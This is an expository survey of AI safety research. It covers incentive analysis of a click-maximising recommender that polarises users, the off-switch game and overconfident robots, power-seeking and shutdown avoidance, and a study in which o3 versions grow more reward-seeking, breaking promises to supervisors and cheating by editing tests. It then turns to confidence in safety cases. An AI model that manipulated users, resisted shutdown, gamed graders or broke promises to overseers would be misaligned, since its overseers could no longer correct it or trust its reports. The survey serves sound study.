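All these criteria are sound and complete, meaning that some choice of numbers produces the incentive if and only if the path is present. An analyst can therefore use the diagram to rule incentives out, but has to calculate whether the system has the remaining ones, because its numbers may differ from those that produce them.

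### A recommender that profits from changing its users

Everitt and colleagues also discuss a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The user's original opinions feed the system's model of the user, which informs the choice of posts. The posts and the original opinions determine the user's later opinions, and the posts and later opinions determine the clicks. A directed path runs from posts through later opinions to clicks, so the diagram allows an incentive to change what the user thinks. Controlling the original opinions would also be useful to the system, but the diagram allows no incentive to do so because the posts come too late to affect them.

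An example with invented figures shows how the incentive can arise. Moderate users click on 10% of balanced posts and 8% of polarising ones. Polarising posts turn half of moderate users into partisans, who click on 20% of polarising posts, while balanced posts don't change users' views. The click rate is then 10% for balanced posts and 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 20% = 14% for polarising ones, so the policy that gets the most clicks is to polarise users.

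To test for an instrumental control incentive on X, we consider what would happen if the decision affected X differently but affected everything else as before. If users saw polarising posts but kept the opinions they would have had after balanced ones, they would click on only 8% of the polarising posts. The other six percentage points come from changing users' opinions, and without them the system would choose balanced posts.

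Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks, using a separate model of how the original user would respond. Balanced posts then score 10% and polarising ones 8%, and changes in the user's opinions no longer affect the reward. The model has to predict the original user's clicks, because training it on the clicks of people who had already seen hundreds of polarising posts would let changed opinions affect the reward again. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post individually.

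This change removes the incentive, but the system may still polarise users. If moderate users clicked on 12% of polarising posts from the start, the redesigned system would still show them those posts, and half of those users would become partisans.

The method depends on a correct diagram. If the designers leave out the arrow from posts to opinions, the analysis will find no incentive to manipulate anyone. The criteria cover only a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, and they do not compare the strengths of different incentives. Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to draw.

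### The off-switch game

Designers sometimes want a response incentive, for example when an agent should react to its shutdown button. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would leave such a button working. A robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off; or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what that is.

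Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers to a human who knows which case applies and chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The extra 4 is the value of the information in the human's choice.

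If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The gain also depends on a link between the human's choice and the value of the action. If the switch went off at random, like a lightning strike, and let the action through with probability q, deferring would be worth 2q, which is never more than acting.

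More generally, let p be the robot's probability that the action is good. When p is at least one half, deferring is worth 10 × (1 − p − e) more than acting. The robot therefore does better by deferring only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. The table shows the values for a human who errs 5% of the time.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring |
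|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

A robot that is certain has nothing to learn from the human, so it gains nothing by deferring and may do worse if the human errs. If the human never errs, the robot is indifferent between deferring and acting on its own.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. They also consider a human who errs more often when little is at stake, and who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). With β = 5, this human allows an action worth 10 in 88% of cases and one worth 1 in 55%. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,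 the gain from deferring is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

where π′ measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with U, and a correction is any case in which the human overrides the robot's best guess. As σ shrinks towards zero, the first term disappears and only the cost of being overruled is left.

Later work reached similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot has less reason to accept shutdown if it is too certain of what an irrational human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with a human of limited rationality, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not sufficient, as the limit of e = 0.4 shows.

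Deference is not always the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. In their calculations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. Strengthening the robot's incentive to defer reduced that value more when it had more actions to choose from.

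### When the robot's prior is wrong

The values in the table are expectations under the robot's own beliefs. Suppose the action is good only 60% of the time, but the robot puts the probability at 99%. If the human errs 5% of the time, the robot expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from deferring, so it acts. Acting yields 2 on average, whereas deferring would have yielded 5.5.

Such a robot also learns little from the human's choice. If it does defer and the human presses the switch, Bayes' rule raises its probability that the action was bad from 1% to only 16%, because human error still seems the more likely explanation. With the correct prior, the probability would be 93%. A robot whose prior assigns the truth zero probability cannot learn it, however many times the human presses the switch.

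Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and leave misspecified models to future work. They also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable its off switch, consult them and then decide for itself. Specifying an objective therefore remains a problem, because designers have to specify a prior over what people want and a model of how people make mistakes, and an error in either can remove the robot's reason to defer.

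### Keeping options open

An agent that doesn't treat shutdown as information may have a more general reason to avoid it, because it can do very little once it is off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into theorems about MDPs.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or carry on and then settle permanently in state A or state B. It maximises its average reward over the long run, and the three final states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutting down is best in only two of the six possible orders. If the agent could settle in any of 99 states instead of two, and every final state had a different reward, shutting down would be best in 1% of the possible orders.

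Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for any reward function by considering every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the futures open to one action include a copy of those open to another, with the states relabelled. If the agent can't reach those futures any other way, the action with more options is optimal under at least as many reshufflings as the other. This is what they mean when they say that keeping options open is optimal for "most" reward functions. They conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown for agents that maximise average reward.

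They define the power of a state as the value an optimal agent could achieve from there, averaged over many reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where γ is the discount factor, V\*(s) is the best achievable value from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being there already. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, and a state in which the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3.

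The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite MDPs that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but have not proved it. They also conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, a claim that goes well beyond the theorems.

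Thorstad argues that we can learn little about how a trained agent will behave by counting reshuffled rewards. An agent maximises the reward it has, and training does not produce that reward by shuffling. Luck alone does not explain why someone values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her, rather than the reverse. Turner and colleagues partly agree, since designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive to seek power.

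Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the states. If we replace the shutdown state in the example above with a "Dreamland" of ten harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, ten of the 12 final states are in Dreamland, so five-sixths of the reshufflings favour going there. Objecting that a sensible agent would see the ten states as equivalent to being off means giving up counting states as a guide to what agents do.

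This objection seems right about probabilities, since the theorems cannot be used to estimate how likely a trained system is to resist shutdown. They do show that an agent can resist shutdown without a built-in survival instinct, so an analyst should check for the incentive. When the reward is known, the analyst can solve the MDP directly, without counting reshufflings.

### Do trained models have beliefs and preferences?

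All the calculations so far assume an agent that predicts the results of its actions, ranks them consistently and picks the best. Researchers have tested separately whether trained systems predict results and whether they rank them consistently.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An analyst can then recover every transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

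√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot achieve together. The agent's first action shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and many such choices narrow down the probability.

With n = 51 and δ = 0.04, the analyst can recover a transition probability of 0.5 to within about 0.10. For a probability of 0.001, such as that of a collision when the car slows down, the error can be as large as 0.0065, more than six times the probability. A highly capable agent may therefore have learned very little about rare accidents.

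Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell as they mastered longer sequences. The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step, which can be optimal without any model of the environment. It also assumes full observability and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover environments where fatal collisions or permanent shutdown can happen. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observed environments.

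A world model is only half of what a rational agent needs. For the other half, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They put each pair in both orders and repeated the questions, because answers can depend on wording and chance. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has a utility with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², and

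P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x 84% of the time.

No utility function can represent a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples of options would be cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models grew more capable, and made up less than 1% of triples for the largest models. Larger models were also more decisive. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

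The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the larger models rank outcomes consistently when asked. It is weaker evidence that they have values, since a program that always chose the description with fewer letters would also produce no cycles. The questions were also hypothetical, and a model's actions may not match its answers. Richens and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that current agents do not satisfy the axioms of rational choice. This is compatible with the low rate of cycles, because the axioms require much more than an absence of cycles, including consistent choices between gambles.

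### What a trained model pursues

Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused on moral grounds, and Thorstad takes such answers as a sign that language models are less likely to follow a badly stated goal to a terrible conclusion. But the answer doesn't show whether the model would behave well when bad behaviour earned more reward.

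*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. In the reinforcement learning they studied, an automated grader scores a language model's outputs. A model that tries to score well with the grader and one that tries to do what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, not how a model should respond.

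The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
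|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed only the grader would score 100% and 0%, and one that followed only the leadership would score the reverse. The late version is much closer to the grader-only pattern. It also responded more strongly than the early version in a second test, which gave it an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator.

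Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four stages of training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. It seems that later models had not simply become better at absorbing documents, because that should have affected every pairing.

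The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. For one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another open model. The documents never mentioned this form of cheating, so the training seems to have taught the models a broader habit of doing what the grader prefers.

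These results call for caution because the evidence that the tendency grows with training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. Both sets of documents also made the early version break its promise much less often than before, which may be a side effect of how much they mentioned honesty. When the researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right party, but in three of four tests it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader.

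Even so, this is the most direct evidence here that reinforcement learning can make a model behave more like an agent maximising its reward, at least on tasks like these. Such a model is a problem for the statistical methods in earlier sections, which assume that tests resemble operation. When the late version had learned that the grader rewards honesty, it broke its promise in 9% of about 300 runs. An assessor with only those runs would use the usual formula to estimate a true rate between about 6% and 12%. More runs of the same kind would narrow that range but would not reveal the 87% rate.

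## How much confidence does a safety case justify?

An assessor can do the statistics correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion by assuming that test runs resemble the conditions of use, as the promise-breaking test in the previous section shows. A safety case states such assumptions next to the evidence so that others can challenge them.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case connects claims to evidence through a series of argument steps. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car brakes in time for pedestrians on country roads". An argument step supports this claim with narrower subclaims, for example that the camera's network detects pedestrians early enough and that the brakes respond within a set time. Further steps support the subclaims in turn until the argument reaches evidence such as test results.

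Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a strict version of this method, Assurance 2.0, in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. Every step has to be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if the subclaims are. This usually requires an extra condition, called a side-claim. For example, an argument that deals with hazards one by one needs the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete.

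Assurance 2.0 also separates what the evidence measures from what the engineers want it to show. The US Army Air Force once asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. The data covered only planes that had returned, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, because many of the planes that did not return had probably been hit there. For the car, the measured claim might be that the network found 93% of pedestrians in the test images, and the useful claim that it will find 93% of pedestrians on the road. The engineers need to justify the step from the first claim to the second separately.

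Good evidence should also be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure of this, for a claim C and evidence E, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

A test that a faulty system passes almost as often as a sound one scores close to zero, however many systems pass it.

A defeater is a doubt that would undermine a claim if it proved correct, such as "nobody in the test images wore reflective clothing". Under Assurance 2.0, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported until the engineers refute the doubt or change the car or the argument to deal with it. They may accept a doubt they cannot remove if the risk is small enough, but small doubts can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable when a hundred are not.

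Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own work. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare developers to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm as long as a prosecutor opposes them. The paper recommends appointing challengers inside the company and then outside it. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) quote an engineer whose team had written a safety case for each release of its product. When the team first looked for doubts systematically, it found about 25 new problems, roughly half of them hard to fix.

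Nobody has a clear rule for when to stop looking for defeaters (reasons to doubt the safety case). Researchers also disagree about whether refuting a defeater should increase confidence. Some think it only restores the confidence people had before they thought of the doubt. Others think it adds confidence and report a score such as "eight doubts resolved out of ten", but a team can inflate that score by listing doubts that are easy to refute.

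### Probability in a claim and confidence in it

The claim "the car misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000" contains a probability that describes the car. An assessor's confidence that the claim is true, say 95%, describes how well the argument and evidence support it. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster is wrong one time in 20, we can be 95% confident in tomorrow's forecast, whatever it predicts.

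Developers can often justify more confidence in a safety case by making a weaker claim. The claim that a model poses no cyber risk is almost impossible to support, but developers may be able to support the claim that the probability of a loss above a stated size is below a stated limit.

The statistical methods for operating records, including conservative Bayesian inference, can supply confidence in a claim about a failure rate. The assessor still has to allow for doubts outside the calculation, for example about whether the log recorded every failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show how such doubts affect the overall risk R:

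R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

where P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it is not.

Suppose an argument supports a collision risk of one in a million per journey, the assessor is 99% confident in it, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Halving the claimed risk would make almost no difference, but raising confidence to 99.9% would reduce the overall risk to about 2 in a million.

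### Twelve methods and nine counterexamples

Many researchers have proposed ways of calculating confidence in a whole argument from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a closely related theory, and one uses weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' own examples to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example that did not suit the test.

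Dempster–Shafer theory separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence, much as subjective logic does. In a method by Ayoub and colleagues, the assessor divides belief about each piece of evidence into three parts that add up to 1: the evidence is sufficient (S), it is insufficient (I), or the assessor does not know (U). If two independent pieces of evidence, a and b, support the same claim, their combined sufficiency is

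S = (SₐS_b + SₐU_b + UₐS_b) / (1 − SₐI_b − IₐS_b)

where the denominator leaves out the cases in which they contradict each other. A fault tree analysis with S = 0.7, I = 0.1 and U = 0.2, combined with tests for which the values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, gives 0.66/0.81, or 0.815. If each piece of evidence concerns a different hazard, the method takes an average instead.

Graydon and Holloway applied the method to a system with 21 hazards. Formal proofs show that the designers have eliminated 20 of them, each with a sufficiency of 0.8, and the last has the 0.815 from above. The average is 0.801. Now suppose someone entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so its proof shows nothing useful and its sufficiency drops to 0.05. The average becomes

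(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

There is now almost no evidence that one of the system's hazards is controlled, yet overall confidence has fallen by less than four percentage points, and the method still rates the argument as acceptable. In another version, one hazard occurs far more often in the operating history than its limit allows, and the result is 0.777.

The average also depends on how the analyst divides the hazards. If the 19 hazards with sound proofs count as one, the average over the remaining three is 0.555, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed.

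Some of the Bayesian networks failed for other reasons. One assesses safety from two separate nodes, one for how often failures occur and one for how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway described two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities. The most severe failure is among the rarest in the first system and the most common in the second, so the second is about a million times as risky. The network gives the same result for both because it doesn't record which severity belongs to which frequency.

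Another network gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 85% sure that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

The inventors had offered little evidence that their methods work. Only two of the twelve methods had been assessed empirically. One assessment was a survey of 21 experts who had watched a presentation. In the other, 31 master's students judged sample arguments. The method's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as those judgements changed when the students judged the same argument again. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same data to set the method's parameters.

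Graydon and Holloway want proponents to show that different assessors reach similar results, that small changes in how an argument is written have little effect on those results, and that systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Agreement between assessors would not be enough, because a method that always returned "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable. Graydon and Holloway do not conclude that the underlying probability theory is wrong.

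### A formula for each kind of argument

Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods fail because they use one calculation both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, assessors resolve the defeaters and check the logic before calculating anything. If they do not accept a subclaim as true, they stop and repair the case. Once the argument passes, they measure its strength with a formula chosen to fit how its subclaims support the parent claim.

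The table applies their formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
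| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| All remove the same doubts | Highest of the three | 0.9 |
| Each removes doubts independently | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidences in the later subclaims, assuming the earlier ones are true. If the shares of risk in the fourth row are unequal, the assessor uses a weighted average.

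The remaining doubt is 45% in the first row and 0.3% in the last, a 150-fold difference computed from the same three numbers. An assessor who wants a high figure is therefore strongly tempted to describe the subclaims as independent ways of removing doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby put the justification for that description into a side-claim and multiply the resulting confidence by the confidence in the side-claim.

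Multiplying by the confidence in a side-claim can be too harsh. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated code analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Multiplying that by 90% confidence in the side-claim that they are independent enough lowers it to 89.6%, which is less than testing gave alone. Doubt about independence is a reason to give the second method little credit, but it shouldn't reduce confidence in the first.

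### Does the reply meet the counterexamples?

Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that none of the NASA counterexamples affects their method. They seem to be right about the counterexample with an incomplete list of hazards. They treat completeness as a side-claim, so 90% confidence in the rest of the argument and 85% confidence in completeness give 76.5% confidence overall. If confidence in completeness were 0.1%, overall confidence would be 0.09%, and the assessors would already have rejected the argument.

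The reply is weaker for the 21 hazards. Their formula for separate shares of risk is also an average, so with equal weights it still gives 0.765. Only the earlier check on the logic stops the argument, because no assessor would accept a claim as true with 5% confidence in it. But if the assessors were 60% confident that one hazard is under control and accepted the claim, the average would be 0.791, barely below the original 0.801. They would notice the problem only if they looked at the individual figures, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

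Weighting the hazards by risk helps more. If the hazard with the failed proof accounted for half the total risk, and the others shared the rest equally, confidence would drop to about 0.43. Weights also keep the result from depending on how an analyst divides up the hazards, since splitting a hazard also splits its weight. Bloomfield and Rushby instead call that counterexample contrived. They argue that a test campaign split into ten parts would give less confidence in each part, which is true of tests but not of a proof that covers several hazards.

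An average also gives the probability of a different claim from the one in the safety case. If each hazard's weight is the probability that it will be the next to arise, the average is the probability that the system will cope with the next hazard. The safety case in the NASA example claims that the designers have dealt with all 21 hazards, and confidence in that claim cannot exceed confidence in its weakest part, which is 5%. Even before the proof failed, when confidence was 0.8 in 20 of the parts and 0.815 in the other, the probability that all 21 were true would have been only about 1% if they were independent.

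Bloomfield and Rushby offer no experiments, so Graydon and Holloway's main demand remains unmet. We do not know whether two teams assessing the same case would choose the same formulas, or whether systems whose cases earn high confidence have fewer accidents.

### A network for a test result

Some subclaims depend on one another in ways that none of these formulas can represent. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network built by hand for the particular argument. Their example is the claim that a program is correct because it passed its tests. The test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test result is right, derives from the same specification as the program, so a mistake in the specification can put the same error in both.

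The specification is correct with probability 0.99. The system is correct with probability 0.99 if the specification is correct and 0.5 if it is not. The probability of passing the tests depends on the system and the oracle.

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect system | 5% | 30% |

Another node represents a check on whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests based on it are likely to reveal its mistakes. A correct specification gets a high rating with probability 0.95 and an incorrect one with probability 0.2. If the specification is correct, the oracle is correct with probability 0.99 after a high rating and 0.7 after a low one. If the specification is incorrect, the oracle is almost always bad.

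Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect system passes its tests 33% of the time without the check, and 13% of the time with it, when testing starts only after a high rating. These figures do not follow from their printed probabilities, because an incorrect system never passes more than 30% of the time in the table above. The printed probabilities give 13.7% without the check and 7.6% with it. The check therefore cuts the acceptance of incorrect systems by a little under half, rather than by the 60% that the reported figures imply.

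The check helps because, without it, most of the incorrect systems that pass have an incorrect specification. Under the same probabilities, the share is nearly three-quarters, compared with only about a third of all incorrect systems. A pass multiplies the odds that the system is correct by about 7 without the check and by about 13 with it.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe their inputs as "plucked from the air", so none of these percentages applies to a real test programme. They value the exercise because it makes people think about how the subclaims depend on one another and which ones to strengthen. The numerical slip does not undermine that use, but it shows how easily a published calculation can contain a wrong figure.

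They also assess the argument without a network, by averaging 97% confidence in the tests, 99% in the specification and 92% in the oracle to get 96%. They say an average suits subclaims that cover separate shares of the risk. But here a wrong specification undermines the conclusion however well the tests went, so it seems more suitable to multiply the three confidence figures, which gives 88%.

### Seven parts of a case for a frontier model

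Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case template for a frontier model, one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The template's top claim is that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk, because the model cannot give attackers much help. Developers can test whether a model helps with known attacks, but not whether it helps with attacks that nobody has thought of. The template therefore relies partly on monitoring after release, and includes the claim that the company can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days.

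The seven-day claim has three subclaims: monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days of detection, and the company takes the model offline within a day of the top claim becoming false. Each subclaim has a side-claim, and so does the step that combines them, for seven parts in total. Barrett and colleagues used the two formulas that Assurance 2.0 offered at the time, the product of the confidences and the sum of the doubts. With invented but moderate values for the parts, the product gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim, and the sum of doubts gave zero.

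Barrett and colleagues then asked how much confidence each part would need for an overall confidence of 95%. If all seven parts have equal confidence p, the product formula requires p⁷ = 0.95 and the sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95. Both give about 99.3%, which they expect to be extremely hard to reach for any part. A complete safety case has many more than seven parts, and with 500, each would need about 99.99%.

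Since then, Bloomfield and Rushby have stopped recommending either formula for general use, because both give very low confidence for large arguments almost regardless of content. But they reworked the example and concluded that the product is exactly correct for the three subclaims, since each assumes the previous steps succeeded. Their new method also multiplies by the confidence in each side-claim, so the 99.3% figure still holds for this fragment, and the seven-day claim is no better supported than before.

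This calculation doesn't apply to every safety case, because it assumes that every part is necessary. If doubts about the parts tended to be right or wrong together, perhaps because the same team runs all three procedures, each part might need less than 99.3% confidence, though never less than 95%. A developer could also add a second way of detecting attacks. With 92% confidence in each of two independent monitors, the remaining doubt would be 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.6%, which is low enough for that part. But the monitors might not be independent, since both could miss a new attack that nobody knew to look for.

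Confidence in monitoring is hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues point out that the safety case relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee new attacks, but an assessor who doubts the monitoring has to estimate the risk from those same attacks. For such estimates, they suggest using language models as the expert panel in a Delphi process, a structured method for collecting expert judgements. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate.

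### What practitioners do

Engineers who write safety cases rarely calculate confidence in them. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on cases for real systems, mostly safety cases. All 19 relied on reviews by colleagues or independent experts, 12 had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system. Thirteen viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

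Several doubted that the methods give trustworthy results, and some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers may believe it. Others did not know how they would defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator. The amount of work is also a deterrent. One recent method based on Dempster–Shafer theory needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for every other claim. An industrial safety case with about 500 elements would need at least 1,500 numbers, most of them matters of judgement.

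The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. The interviews also recorded people's preferences without measuring how well the methods work. Review is universal, but one participant thought that engineers trust it too much, and reviewers who share an assumption will all miss the same defeater. Only six of the 19 had used a confidence assessment to help decide whether to release a system, while 14 had used one to communicate with managers, customers or others with an interest in the system.

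An approach without numbers may suit these engineers better. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) label each claim true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence clearly supports that label, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and method are trustworthy. If the justification for an argument step is not established, the parent claim is uncertain, however good the rest of the evidence is.

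Their example is a learned component that finds as many cracks in photographs as human experts do in the same photographs. The experts might find more if they inspected the structure in person, so the claim that the component matches a physical inspection remains uncertain. An average might well have hidden that gap. But a single uncertain claim that the argument needs makes the whole case uncertain, and the labels do not show which of several gaps matters most. The researchers have not yet tested the method on real cases.

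### What standards and regulators ask for

Britain adopted safety cases after a government committee in the 1970s found that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Companies in several industries now have to identify their own hazards and argue that they have controlled them. According to Graydon and Holloway, regulators have to decide whether an argument is good enough without an agreed way to measure its strength.

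Some standards prescribe work instead of a level of confidence. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical aircraft software and fewer where a failure would do less harm. A developer can meet all of them without anyone stating a level of confidence. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no comparable standard, which leaves each developer to decide how much work is enough.

UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It lists topics that the case must address but leaves the choice of engineering methods to the developer. It also asks for indicators that show during operation whether the claims still hold. For the braking car, one indicator might be how often the network loses track of a pedestrian it had detected. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles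 and likewise asks for an argument, backed by evidence, that the AI components are safe. Some of the engineers whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed use UL 4600 as a checklist. One engineer complained that standards require a safety case without explaining how to assess confidence in it.

Nuclear safety cases sometimes include a number in the top claim, such as a maximum probability that a shutdown system fails when needed. For software in such systems, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects both evidence that the developer followed good practice and independent checks of the finished product. These two kinds of evidence support each other, but an assessor who multiplied the probabilities that each is misleading would have to show that they do not share a weakness, such as failing to detect a mistake in the specification.

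A safety case for an AI system may also go out of date quickly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications run on another company's language model, which that company may change without notice. The test results in the safety case then come from a model that is no longer in use, much as a car's driving record may come from an older version of its software.

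## Can the probability of harm from general-purpose AI be estimated?

A general-purpose AI model has no fixed task, unlike the braking car, whose designers also chose the roads on which it may drive. The same language model might translate a letter, repair a hospital's software or help a criminal write a convincing email, and its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. Most of the methods described so far estimate how often a system fails at a known task in known conditions, so it is not obvious how to apply them to a general-purpose model.

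General-purpose models also have human adversaries. Suppose a safeguard lets through one harmful request in 10,000. An attacker who tries 10,000 unrelated wordings has a 63% chance of getting past it, and can then share the wording that worked. A failure rate measured on random requests is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers succeed.

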